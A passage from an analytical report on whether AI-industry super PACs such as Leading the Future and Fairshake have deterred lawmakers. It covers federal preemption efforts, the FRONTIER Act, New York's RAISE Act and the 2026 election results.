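| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill by members of both parties | No floor vote by mid-September |

Leading the Future and its nonprofit were running their $10 million advertising campaign for preemption around the time of the first of these attempts. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described Republican lawmakers as "again shopping" the preemption language. That attempt failed less than four months after the network launched, which may have been too soon for a fair test of the money's influence.

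Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) noted that it would affect California most, because the state has passed more AI rules since 2016 than any other. The order gave the industry some of what it wanted, but it is poor evidence that super PACs influence lawmakers, because no lawmaker had to vote for it. Some of Leading the Future's donors had a more direct way to reach the president. Moore lists Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc.

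Trump's order has not stopped the states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so despite his warning. Colorado did replace its 2024 AI law in May with a milder one based on giving people notice. But the state was facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so legal pressure is a more obvious explanation for the change than fear of a super PAC.

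### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. The leading proposal to do so began as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

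In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the companies that use AI. These limits on states are much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and the bill would also set federal requirements, which the moratorium did not.

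The bill has since moved further from what Leading the Future wants. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. AI companies would still face different rules in different states, which Leading the Future was founded to prevent. Broadband Breakfast expects the question to move to the new Democratic House in January.

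Congress was not close to agreement before the election either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. If the network deterred anyone, it may have been members who would otherwise have pushed for strict federal rules. But Trump could have vetoed those rules, so Congress had little reason to pass them even without pressure from a super PAC.

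Republican leaders remain committed to preemption. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in July that it would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said both parties disliked "preempting with nothing" but noted that many Democrats had recently supported national privacy standards for children as a minimum. A compromise is therefore possible, but would probably resemble Trahan's proposal more than Scalise's.

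### New York's RAISE Act

The best evidence that the money deters lawmakers from regulating AI is the weakening of New York's RAISE Act. The state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes she wanted, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

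Think Big received most of its early money on December 15, and its advertising against Alex Bores came mainly in 2026. So if the network influenced the deal, it did so mostly through the prospect of future spending, which fits the deterrence argument.

But Hochul had other reasons to compromise. AI companies were lobbying against the bill, and many of them could accept California's milder law as a model. Trump had also just threatened to sue states over AI laws. New York enacted its law despite that threat and a super PAC that claimed to have $100 million. From January 1, 2027, large AI developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

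Leading the Future's support for the final law may be sincere, but it also lets the network avoid counting the law as a defeat. Illinois then passed its own AI law, SB 315, in 2026, so the campaign against Bores did not deter every state legislature from regulating AI.

It also did not make Micah Lasher, the winner of that race, cautious. He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin. They also report that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election, which he won.

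### The threat after November

White argues that the November results have made the networks look much less dominant and therefore less frightening to lawmakers. Brown's return to the Senate is the most damaging result for Fairshake, because his earlier defeat had been the best demonstration of its power, and other senators will now work alongside someone it failed to keep out.

The Democratic majorities are also a problem for the crypto industry. The CLARITY Act expires with the current Congress, so both chambers would have to pass it again. Elizabeth Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee as its senior Democrat, and she could hold up the bill as Brown could when he was chairman. She was re-elected in 2024, so Fairshake has little to threaten her with before 2030.

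Both networks also have less money in reserve than they did after 2024 or at the start of 2026. Fairshake would have about $45 million left, based on its starting cash and the donations it received through March, minus its spending on candidates. That estimate excludes overheads and any later donations. Leading the Future has just over $20 million, according to Stan, which is less than half of what its super PACs held in January.

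Crypto's donors have replaced such sums before, so Fairshake could rebuild its fund before 2028. It is less certain that Leading the Future will do the same. Hashim and Irwin expect its remaining donors to regroup around a "likely much more partisan" plan for that election. Such a plan might bring in Republican money, but it would weaken the network's influence over Democrats, who gain nothing by voting as it wants if it is going to oppose them anyway.

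A lawmaker whom Leading the Future attacks over AI can hope for help from Public First, an opposing group that said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to CNBC.

Lawmakers may well remain somewhat afraid of the money even when its candidates lose. A member who expects to win by one point has reason to worry about advertising that could shift the margin by two, regardless of the result in Ohio. The threat is probably greatest in primaries, although the three candidates Fairshake spent the most to defeat in the 2026 primaries all survived.
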